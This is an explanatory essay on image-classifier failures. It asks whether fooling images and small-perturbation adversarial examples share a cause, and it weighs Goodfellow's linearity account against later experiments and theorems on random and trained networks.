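# Do fooling images and small-perturbation adversarial examples have the same cause?

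## The two failures and what a shared cause would predict

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "school bus". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn to do this from large sets of labelled images. They fail in two odd ways. Someone can alter a photograph of a lion so slightly that no viewer notices, yet the network labels it "library". This is a *small-perturbation adversarial example*. Someone can also build a picture that looks like television static, yet the network labels it "lion" with more than 99% confidence. This is a *fooling image*. Researchers described the two about a year apart, using overlapping methods, and one might naturally suspect that the same defect causes both. If so, a repair for one failure should also help with the other.

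### Scores, gradients and distances

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

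Suppose a three-class network gives a picture the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. *Confidence* means the probability of the top class, or of a named target class. If the cat logit rises from 2 to 10 and the others don't change, confidence in "cat" rises to 99.98%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even for a picture that resembles none of the classes. An even split of 33% each would be harmless for such a picture, but the formula doesn't guarantee one.

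The *gradient with respect to the input* gives the rate at which a score changes as each pixel value changes. For a two-pixel image whose score is the logit $3x_1-2x_2$, the gradient is $(3,-2)$, so raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same calculation to change the pixels. Each such change is called a *gradient step*. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so attacks usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

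We can measure how far an image has moved by the L2 norm of the change, which is its ordinary Euclidean length, or by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. For the change $(0.03,-0.04)$, the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04. On real images, the two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 3.9 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01, while flipping one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

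### What counts as each failure

Write $f(x)$ for the class with the largest logit. Let $x$ be a real image with true label $y$, which the network classifies correctly, and let $\varepsilon$ be the *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed. A small-perturbation adversarial example is an image $x+r$ such that

$$\|r\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad x+r\in[0,1]^m,\qquad f(x+r)\neq y,$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. The definition carries the label $y$ over from the starting image to the altered one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, state this as an assumption: they count an output as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, and they take their perturbations to be too small to change the true class. With a large enough budget the assumption breaks, since one could repaint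 the lion as a library.

A fooling image has no starting image, no true label and no budget. Fix a confidence threshold $\tau$, say 0.99. An image $x$ in $[0,1]^m$ is a fooling image if no human would assign it to any class on the list and

$$\max_k\, p_k(x)\ge\tau.$$

High confidence is essential to the definition of a fooling image. A classifier with no "none of these" option has to return some label for static, so doing so is a failure only if the classifier is nearly certain of the label. But a small perturbation causes a failure as soon as it changes the label, even if the wrong class wins with only 40% confidence.

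Usage in the literature is looser. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that "adversarial" has no precise definition. They say it most commonly means an input close to a real data point that the network classifies wrongly *with a high score*. They describe meaningless images with confident labels as a second, related type, also known as "rubbish class examples". Requiring a high score in both definitions makes the two failures look more alike than they have to be.

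Finding a fooling image and finding a small-perturbation adversarial example are similar search problems. Both can be posed as raising the score of class $t$ as far as possible, but the adversarial search is limited to a small ball around a photograph, while the fooling search covers every possible image. If the L-infinity budget grows to 1, the ball also covers every possible image and the difference in constraint disappears. The same gradient code therefore finds both. This is some reason to suspect a common cause but very weak evidence for one, because the two searches could succeed for different reasons.

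### Small changes to real images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the change to an image, measured by L2 norm, that was the smallest needed to make a network output a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a deep network, so they used a standard optimizer to trade off the size of the change against the loss on the wrong label. They succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, label assorted pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value.

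Random noise is far less effective than optimized distortion at causing errors. Optimized distortions averaging 0.058 made a small network with two hidden layers misclassify every handwritten digit. Gaussian noise of 0.3, about five times as large, made the same network misclassify 5% of digits.

Two of their other results are relevant to the cause. Examples made for one network often fooled another, including networks with different architectures and networks trained on separate data, though in their digit experiments the rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. The failure also didn't require depth, since a linear softmax classifier with no hidden layer failed completely at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same distortion as for the deeper network.

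### Confident labels for unrecognizable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) attacked two trained networks without starting from a photograph. LeNet classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet sorts ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 classes, and its top prediction is wrong 42.6% of the time.

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In each round, it picks a stored image, mutates it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than the one stored for that class, it replaces it. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

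Nguyen and colleagues used two encodings, which determine how an image can mutate. The *direct* encoding stores a separate number for every pixel value, starts from uniform noise and mutates the numbers independently, so its images look like static. The second uses a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because a CPPN is built from functions such as sines and Gaussians, its images tend to have symmetric and repeating patterns. CPPNs can also produce recognizable objects, which visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred by picking the pictures they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable images too.

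On MNIST, both encodings produced unrecognizable images with a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although it passed 99% for 45 of them. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on the ones it classified correctly.

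The CPPN images often contain fragments of the target class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". When the experimenters erased some of the repeated fragments, confidence in many images fell slightly. The images also varied widely, although Szegedy's result had suggested that evolution might produce nearly identical images for all classes, a tiny change apart. This variety is only weak evidence that the two failures differ, because nothing in the search rewarded staying close to an earlier image.

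Nguyen and colleagues made a third kind of fooling image by gradient ascent. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a chosen class's probability until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognizable. Adding penalties that favour smoother images made them more recognizable but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

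The gap between 21.59% and 88.11% invites the reading that AlexNet resists static. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, show that it was largely a matter of search effort. They repeated both evolutionary attacks at the original settings, closely matching the old medians, and then allowed 50,000 queries per class. They also ran the attacks on ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and added an attack of their own that starts from a black canvas, changes one colour value of one pixel at a time and keeps the change only if confidence rises. The median confidences, in percent, were:

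| Network | CPPN, original effort | CPPN, 50,000 queries | Direct, original effort | Direct, 50,000 queries | Single-pixel search, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 | 99.15 | 25.89 | 99.91 | 96.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 | 81.82 | 28.67 | 79.51 | 98.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 | 92.41 | 95.08 | 99.49 | 99.61 |

The single-pixel search altered a median of less than 4% of the canvas. The effect also doesn't seem to need a softmax. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of search to OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which turn images into vectors for comparison instead of classifying them. Nearly blank canvases were the best match for the chosen target, among 1,000 candidates, in 94.1% of cases on OpenCLIP with ImageNet class names as targets and 85.8% on DINOv3. These results measure similarity, not confidence, so the images fall outside the definition above,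 but they make it hard to attribute the whole effect to probabilities having to add up to 100%.

### How unrecognizable the images are

Psychologists have tested the definition's clause that "no human would assign it to any class". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people 48 of the CPPN images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and asked which label the network had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

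Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found the agreement much weaker than it sounds. When participants chose from all 48 labels, they matched the network on an average of about 10% of the images, where chance is 2%, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. Much of the effect came from a few images, such as one labelled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. In a new experiment with ten of the images, the alternative labels named objects that shared the image's obvious colours and shapes, and agreement fell nearly to chance (28.5%, against 25%). Agreement was at chance for static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues generated to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18.

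So the static clearly meets the definition, but only some of the CPPN images do. Confidently labeling a drawing of a fence "chain-link fence" is hardly an error, and a median over 1,000 classes combines such cases with real errors. An explanation of fooling images therefore needs to account mainly for the static and the nearly blank canvases.

### Transfer and retraining

Fooling images transfer between networks, as small perturbations do. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and evolved CPPN images to fool each one. The other network gave the same top label in 64.4% of cases on average on ImageNet and 46.0% on MNIST, but both ImageNet networks were more than 99% confident on only 6.1% of the images. The rates were lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet,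 and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. The ImageNet rates are far above chance for 1,000 classes but well below 100%, so part of what the search exploits comes from the data or from something the networks have in common, and part is specific to each network.

Retraining MNIST networks with an added class for fooling images did not stop new images from fooling them. The experimenters evolved CPPN images against a network, added them to the training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network, and repeated this until they had 15 networks. Median confidence in new fooling images occasionally fell, as it did to 72.52% for the fourth network, but it always recovered. It was 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though fooling images by then made up about a quarter of the training set.

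On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect, with some evidence, that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also labelled 45 of 70 PicBreeder images as CPPN products, including pictures people can recognize, because it had learned to spot a style of drawing. Confidence did drop for images from that generator, but this is poor evidence that the network had stopped being overconfident on meaningless input in general.

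The retraining experiment in *SPOOF* fits this reading without confirming it. With 10,000 fooling images in an extra class, AlexNet's median under the original CPPN attack fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. The single-pixel search again exceeded 97% on all three networks when given three times as many queries. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas the 2014 experiment trained the whole network, so the weak result may reflect the more limited retraining. ResNet-50 under the direct encoding was a large exception, with its median falling from 79.51% to 2.60%.

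Nguyen and colleagues attributed fooling images to the size of the region a classifier assigns to each class, and suggested that a model of the image distribution might be harder to fool. Other researchers have blamed linearity, distance from the training data, or the features a network learns. Each of these could explain one failure without explaining the other.

### Three tests for a shared cause

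The tests below come from none of the papers above. They are a yardstick set up here for judging the explanations.

The *simple-model test* checks whether the proposed mechanism is enough to produce both failures. It uses a model simple enough to analyse on paper, containing the mechanism and as little else as possible. The linear softmax classifier is an obvious candidate, because Szegedy's experiments already show that it errs under small perturbations. To pass, the mechanism must also yield near-certain labels for meaningless inputs in the same model, without an assumption added just to produce them.

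The *intervention test* is to weaken the mechanism and measure both failures again. The measurement has to use new attacks, preferably of several kinds, because otherwise a network that has only learned to spot CPPN drawings would pass. Training on examples of a failure can suppress those examples without changing the mechanism, and the result then provides little evidence for or against a shared cause.

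The *comparison test* looks across many models. If one mechanism causes both failures and its strength varies from model to model, then models that are more vulnerable to small perturbations should also be easier to fool. But how easily a model is fooled depends on the type of image. In the table above, AlexNet is the easiest of the three networks to fool with CPPN images and, at the original effort, the hardest to fool with static. Any ranking is also unreliable until the searches have run long enough to stop improving. *SPOOF* reports only fooling, so its results can't show whether the two failures are correlated. Even a clean correlation could reflect some third difference between the models, such as how long they trained, that affects both.

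These tests distinguish a condition that both failures need from a sufficient cause, which produces both whenever it is present. Both failures need a classifier that returns an answer for pixel patterns its training data never covered. A classifier that refused every unfamiliar input would show less of both failures, so a mere condition can pass the intervention test. It fails the simple-model test because many functions give an answer everywhere without being fragile near the data or confident far from it. A sufficient cause can also give misleading results. A mechanism might be enough to produce both failures in a simple model while large networks have further causes for each. Weakening the mechanism would then reduce both failures only partly, and the correlation between them across models could be weak even though the shared cause is real.

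## Linearity as a cause of small-perturbation errors

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that small perturbations succeed because deep networks are extremely nonlinear. They pictured the wrongly labelled images as rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals. But they also found that a linear softmax classifier has the same weakness, which fits badly with that guess. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks fail because they are too linear. They applied the same explanation to fooling images, which makes linearity an early candidate for a shared cause.

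### How tiny changes add up

Digital images usually store 8 bits per colour value, so they carry no information about differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. The linearity argument starts from the premise that a classifier should not change its label if no pixel value changes by more than that.

Now take a linear score $w\cdot x$ and add a perturbation $\eta$. The score changes by $w\cdot\eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, each term $w_i\eta_i$ is at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\eta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ with the sign of $w_i$. Summing over all $n$ inputs gives

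$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon mn,$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. The largest change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$ however big the image is, while the change in the score grows with $n$.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With an illustrative mean absolute weight of 0.02 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the aligned perturbation changes the score by $0.25\times0.02\times784=3.92$. In a two-class model, that would lower a score of 2 (88% confidence in the correct class) to −1.92 (87% confidence in the wrong class). If the perturbation's signs are random instead, and the weights are all equal in size, it adds 784 terms of plus or minus 0.005. Most of these cancel, and the typical total is $0.005\times\sqrt{784}=0.14$. The aligned change is larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is 28 here and 388 for a colour image of 224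 by 224 pixels. This explains Szegedy's observation that noise does much less damage than an optimized distortion of the same size.

The remaining premise, that deep networks behave almost linearly near real images, is empirical. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because engineers choose nearly linear components to make networks easier to train. One such component, the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Another, the *maxout* unit, outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even networks built from S-shaped sigmoid units work best when most units stay in the straight middle part of the curve.

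### The fast gradient sign method

If the premise holds, an attacker can treat a deep network as if it were linear. Let $J(\theta,x,y)$ be the training loss for a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. For a small perturbation,

$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\eta\cdot\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y).$$

The gradient now plays the part of $w$, so the same maximization gives

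$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs one gradient computation, whereas Szegedy's attack ran an optimizer for every image. For a two-class linear model the formula is exact, and no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon=0.25$. They also tested models with ten classes, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs:

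| Model | Data | $\varepsilon$ | Error | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people still read the altered digits without difficulty. They also changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph using $\varepsilon=0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

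Near-linearity predicts that a single step will succeed, but a step that large could also land in the wrong class if the network were far from linear. A plot of the maxout network's ten logits is more direct evidence. As one image of a 4 moves along the attack direction, each logit follows a line with a few bends, and the wrong labels persist over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Errors scattered like the rational numbers among the reals would not produce this pattern. However, the plot covers only one image and one network.

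The control, in the last row of the table, is a *radial basis function* (RBF) network. It is strongly nonlinear because the probability it gives a class falls off with distance from a learned centre. Goodfellow and colleagues call it resistant because its confidence drops from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on the perturbed digits it gets wrong. But a small-perturbation adversarial example needs only a wrong label, and the RBF network still mislabelled more than half the perturbed digits. Some of those errors may be ordinary mistakes by a weak classifier. The comparison is therefore better evidence that linearity makes the errors confident than that it causes them.

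### Agreement on the wrong label

Separately trained networks often give the same wrong label to an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data, and that classifier's weights change little with which part of the data it is trained on. They made adversarial digits for a maxout network, kept the ones it misclassified and tested a softmax classifier and an RBF network on them. The softmax classifier assigned the maxout network's label to 54.6% of these digits, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%.

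Much of that difference arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes on these digits. On digits that both models in a pair got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and with the RBF network 54.3% of the time. With nine possible wrong labels, chance agreement is about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the RBF network's high agreement to a linear component in its behaviour. It could also arise because some digits look more alike than others, so that almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. The 30-point gap between the two networks is therefore better evidence for linearity than the 84.6% alone.

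Averaging several networks does little to prevent small-perturbation errors. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, misclassified 87.9% of digits perturbed to fool just one member. If the errors were specific to each network, the other eleven should have corrected that member's mistakes.

### Training against one step, attacking with many

Goodfellow and colleagues next trained a larger maxout network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on perturbed images, which they regenerated as the network changed. Its error under the fast gradient sign attack was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The dot-product argument also predicts this, because random noise's contributions to the dot product mostly cancel.

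The improvement also shows that deep networks can be less fragile than ordinary training makes them. A network with a hidden layer can score training images differently while keeping its score constant around each one, which a linear model can't do.

But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack that the network had trained against. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Madry and colleagues later found such networks still vulnerable to attacks with several gradient steps. Extra steps would not help against a two-class linear model, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere and the first step already produces the best perturbation of the allowed size. If a network withstands one step but fails under several, its loss must curve within the allowed range of perturbations,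 so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where the errors are. Such a network has become less linear while remaining vulnerable to much the same degree.

This gap is smaller in ordinary networks. The single step changed pixels by 0.25 and failed to fool the network on about a tenth of the digits, whereas Szegedy's many-step optimizer fooled a small MNIST network on every digit with less than a quarter of that distortion. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks, but a linear approximation evidently misses errors much closer to the image.

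### Tanay and Griffin's objections

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the claim that high dimension makes the problem worse. They point out that the change $w\cdot\eta$ grows with $n$, but so does the score $w\cdot x$ if the larger image has the same mix of weights and pixel values, so the ratio between the two stays constant.

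They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies $n$ by 51. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, the perturbations needed an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly over the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, and the perturbations looked equally strong.

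The objection holds for enlarged digits but not for every linear classifier. Enlarging an image makes neighbouring pixels nearly equal, and their learned weights become nearly equal too, so $w\cdot x$ grows with $n$ as fast as the effect of an aligned perturbation does. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, $w\cdot x$ grows only like $\sqrt n$, and the perturbation's effect exceeds it as $n$ increases. The original argument omits the condition that, in a two-class linear model, a perturbation within the budget can flip the label only if the score is smaller in absolute value than $\varepsilon mn$. In the worked case above, the perturbation flips a digit with a score of 2 but not one with a score of 5.

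Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which this condition fails. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. A step of 0.25 per pixel therefore changes the score by about 1,250, but the boundary is 2,500 away. To reach it, an attacker must turn the whole right half grey, and going further produces a genuine member of the other class. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples, so linearity and high dimension together aren't enough to cause them.

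Tanay and Griffin's last objection is that linear classifiers on MNIST have a different problem from deep networks on ImageNet. The perturbation that fools the linear model is visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, while the one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and resembles fine-grained noise. However, this comparison changes both the model and the data. On MNIST alone, Szegedy's linear classifier and deeper network failed at about the same distortion, so much of the difference in visibility may come from the images. The difference in appearance is harder to dismiss, and it led Tanay and Griffin to attribute the errors to decision boundaries that tilt towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

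### Random networks are nearly linear

Later theorists asked when a network is close enough to linear for the dot-product argument to apply. Most of them studied networks with random weights, which are easier to analyse than trained ones.

If a linear function $w\cdot x$ has a weight vector $w$ of length 1 that points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, its score is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ in absolute value. This is also the L2 distance from $x$ to the boundary. The distance is about 3.6% of the image's length for an image with 784 values, and about 0.26% for one with 150,528 values. The score is small here because the weights were chosen independently of the image.

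Daniely and Schacham (*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) proved that the same distance, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to flip the output of most random ReLU networks whose layers narrow rapidly. Their attack follows the gradient continuously. Bubeck and colleagues showed that one gradient step is enough for random two-layer networks over a wide range of widths, and described their theorems as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis.

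Their proof makes the near-linearity precise. When the input is scaled to length $\sqrt d$, with high probability the output $f(x)$ and the length of its gradient both stay about the same size as $d$ grows. Flipping the sign of the output therefore takes a step of roughly constant length. For smooth activation functions, the gradient changes by at most about $1/\sqrt d$ per unit of distance, so it hardly changes over that step. The function may be very complicated at distances comparable to $\sqrt d$, but the attack moves the input much less than that. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so Bubeck and colleagues bounded the total change in the gradient instead. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers two-layer networks with other activation functions and shows that, as the input dimension and the width grow, the perturbation needed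 shrinks to zero relative to the input.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. Small perturbations work again because the function is almost linear around the input. But the constants in the bound grow exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that when the number of layers grows like a power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, so no small perturbation will flip its output.

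Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The early theorems don't cover these networks, but Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that one gradient step of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ flips the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. Their proof requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen much, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, although they conjecture that the result extends to it.

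### Trained networks

A random network has learned nothing, so its flips aren't really errors. Training might also remove the reason its scores are small, since it pushes the scores of real images away from the boundary. In a small check on trained networks, Daniely and Schacham scaled MNIST digits to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ equals 1, and trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to separate even digits from odd ones. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, gradient descent found a flip within a few units. Trained networks therefore have boundaries about as close as the random theory suggests. This doesn't establish that they are nearly linear over that distance; Bartlett and colleagues list whether they are as an open question.

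Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved a result about training itself. They considered two-layer ReLU networks and training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles to one another. For such data a robust network exists. It gives each training example its own hidden unit, which is active only near that example, and an attacker must move an input by a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$ to change its label. Gradient training doesn't find this network. If it fits the data, it converges towards a solution that one perturbation defeats on every training example:

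$$z=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i,$$

where the labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1 and $\eta$ is now a small positive number. Subtracting $z$ flips the positive examples and adding it flips the negative ones. When the number of examples is proportional to $d$ and they are almost exactly at right angles, the length of $z$ stays constant as $d$ grows.

This happens because small effects again add up, this time over training examples as well as pixels. Training makes each hidden unit's weights a weighted sum of training examples. A single input overlaps with essentially one term of that sum, while $z$ overlaps a little with all of them, so a short $z$ can shift the unit as much as a whole image does. Because $z$ depends only on the training data, it works on every such network trained on those data, whatever its width or starting weights. This proves, in a simple setting, a counterpart to Goodfellow's idea that networks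 share attack directions because they learn from the same examples.

The theorem requires that there be fewer examples than input dimensions, or at least that few examples lie exactly at the margin. MNIST, with 60,000 training images in 784 dimensions, fails the first condition. In experiments on datasets with many more examples than dimensions, which the proof doesn't cover, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels.

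In the linear account, many small changes add up when they all push the output in the same direction, and this part still holds. It explains why a perturbation in a chosen direction does so much more damage than noise, and it helps explain why one perturbation can work on many images and networks. Linearity alone doesn't explain why real images lie so close to a boundary. The half-black, half-white images show that a linear classifier can keep images far from its boundary, and Vardi's robust network shows that a ReLU network can too, even though gradient training produces a fragile one.

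## Confident errors reached from noise

The linearity argument so far concerns real images that a small change pushes across a boundary. In an appendix to the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues extended it to fooling images, which they call *rubbish class examples*. This was the first explicit claim that one mechanism explains both failures. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the data, so a linear classifier can assign higher confidence to an input far from everything it trained on than to a real photograph. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow restated the claim for a general audience, attributing many of the mistakes of both kinds to overconfident extrapolation.

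### The same step from two starting points

In the two-class example from the previous section, a step of 0.25 per pixel raised the score by 3.92, enough to move a real image from −2 to +1.92 and flip its label. Adding the same step to a noise image with a score of 0 raises the classifier's confidence from 50% to 98%, though the image still looks like noise.

The quantity $\varepsilon mn$ (step size times mean absolute weight times number of pixels) decides both outcomes. A real image with score $s$ changes label when this quantity exceeds $|s|$, and a noise image with a score of 0 reaches confidence $\tau$ when

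$$\varepsilon mn\ge\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},$$

which is 4.6 for $\tau=0.99$. If the classifier labels a real image with 99% confidence, $|s|$ is also 4.6. So in a linear two-class model, any budget that can flip a real image can also lift zero-score noise to the confidence the real image had, as long as the noise has room to move within the pixel range.

Confident errors can become easier to reach from noise without any change in the small-perturbation adversarial examples. Multiplying every weight by 10 also multiplies $s$ by 10, which changes no labels and so leaves those adversarial examples the same. But the step that takes noise to 99% confidence shrinks from 0.29 per pixel to 0.029.

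Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-black, half-white images is an extreme case. It has no small-perturbation adversarial examples, and in effect it compares the total brightness of the right half with 2,500. Suppose its raw score is used as a two-class logit. In uniform noise, the right half's total brightness averages 2,500 with a standard deviation of about 20, so roughly 82% of noise images score more than 4.6 from the boundary and are labeled with at least 99% confidence. Dividing all the weights by 500 leaves every label unchanged and still gives real images 99.3% confidence, but it lowers the confidence on noise to about 51%. A linear model can therefore be very confident about noise without being fragile near its data, and its confidence on noise depends on the size of its weights.

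### Noise straight from the generator

Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers on unoptimized noise. For MNIST, they drew 10,000 images, taking each pixel value independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For CIFAR-10, they drew 1,000. A sensible ten-class softmax would give each class a probability of about 0.1 on such images, and they counted an error whenever any class got more than 0.5.

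| Model | Data | Noise images counted as errors | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate sigmoid outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Separate sigmoid outputs give each class its own yes-or-no probability, so the network can reject all ten. It still accepted at least one class for 68% of the noise images, so the softmax's requirement that probabilities add up to 100% can explain only part of the failure.

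The linear model's result shows that the failure doesn't need depth, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Errors were counted if their confidence was above 50%, far below the 99% used here to define a fooling image. Since their mean confidence was 70.8%, fewer than half of them can have reached 99%. The maxout network also did much worse than the linear model, which is odd if linearity is the only cause. The size of the weights might explain this, because the slopes of stacked layers can multiply to make the overall slope steeper.

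Networks mistake plain noise for only some classes. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's errors were labels of "5" and none were "8". On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of errors were labels of "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". Goodfellow mentions another network that labelled roughly 70% of noise samples "horse" with high confidence, so the favoured class varies between networks.

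The noise also differed from real images in scale. MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, but half of all standard Gaussian values are negative and another 16% are above 1, so about two thirds of the values in each noise image are not valid pixels. A typical noise image has an L2 length of 28, the same as an all-white image, the longest valid MNIST input. For CIFAR-10, preprocessing gave the real images a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the noise had twice the spread of the data. In the linear account, longer inputs get more confident labels. Because the noise was both meaningless and oversized, these tests can't show which property caused the confident errors.

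### One gradient step from noise

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a noise image $x$ and added $\varepsilon\nabla_x p(y=i\mid x)$, a single gradient step towards a chosen class $i$. On CIFAR-10, this gave the chosen class at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. Airplanes were hardest, at 24.7%, so an attacker who draws fresh noise after each failure needs about four attempts. Attempts to produce frogs and trucks always succeeded. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues were more elaborate than necessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, which has so many classes that a step towards one can accidentally raise the probability of another.

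The network confidently labelled 93.4% of plain noise images and never chose "truck", but after one optimization step it labelled every sample "truck". Testing with plain noise alone can therefore make a network seem much harder to fool than it is.

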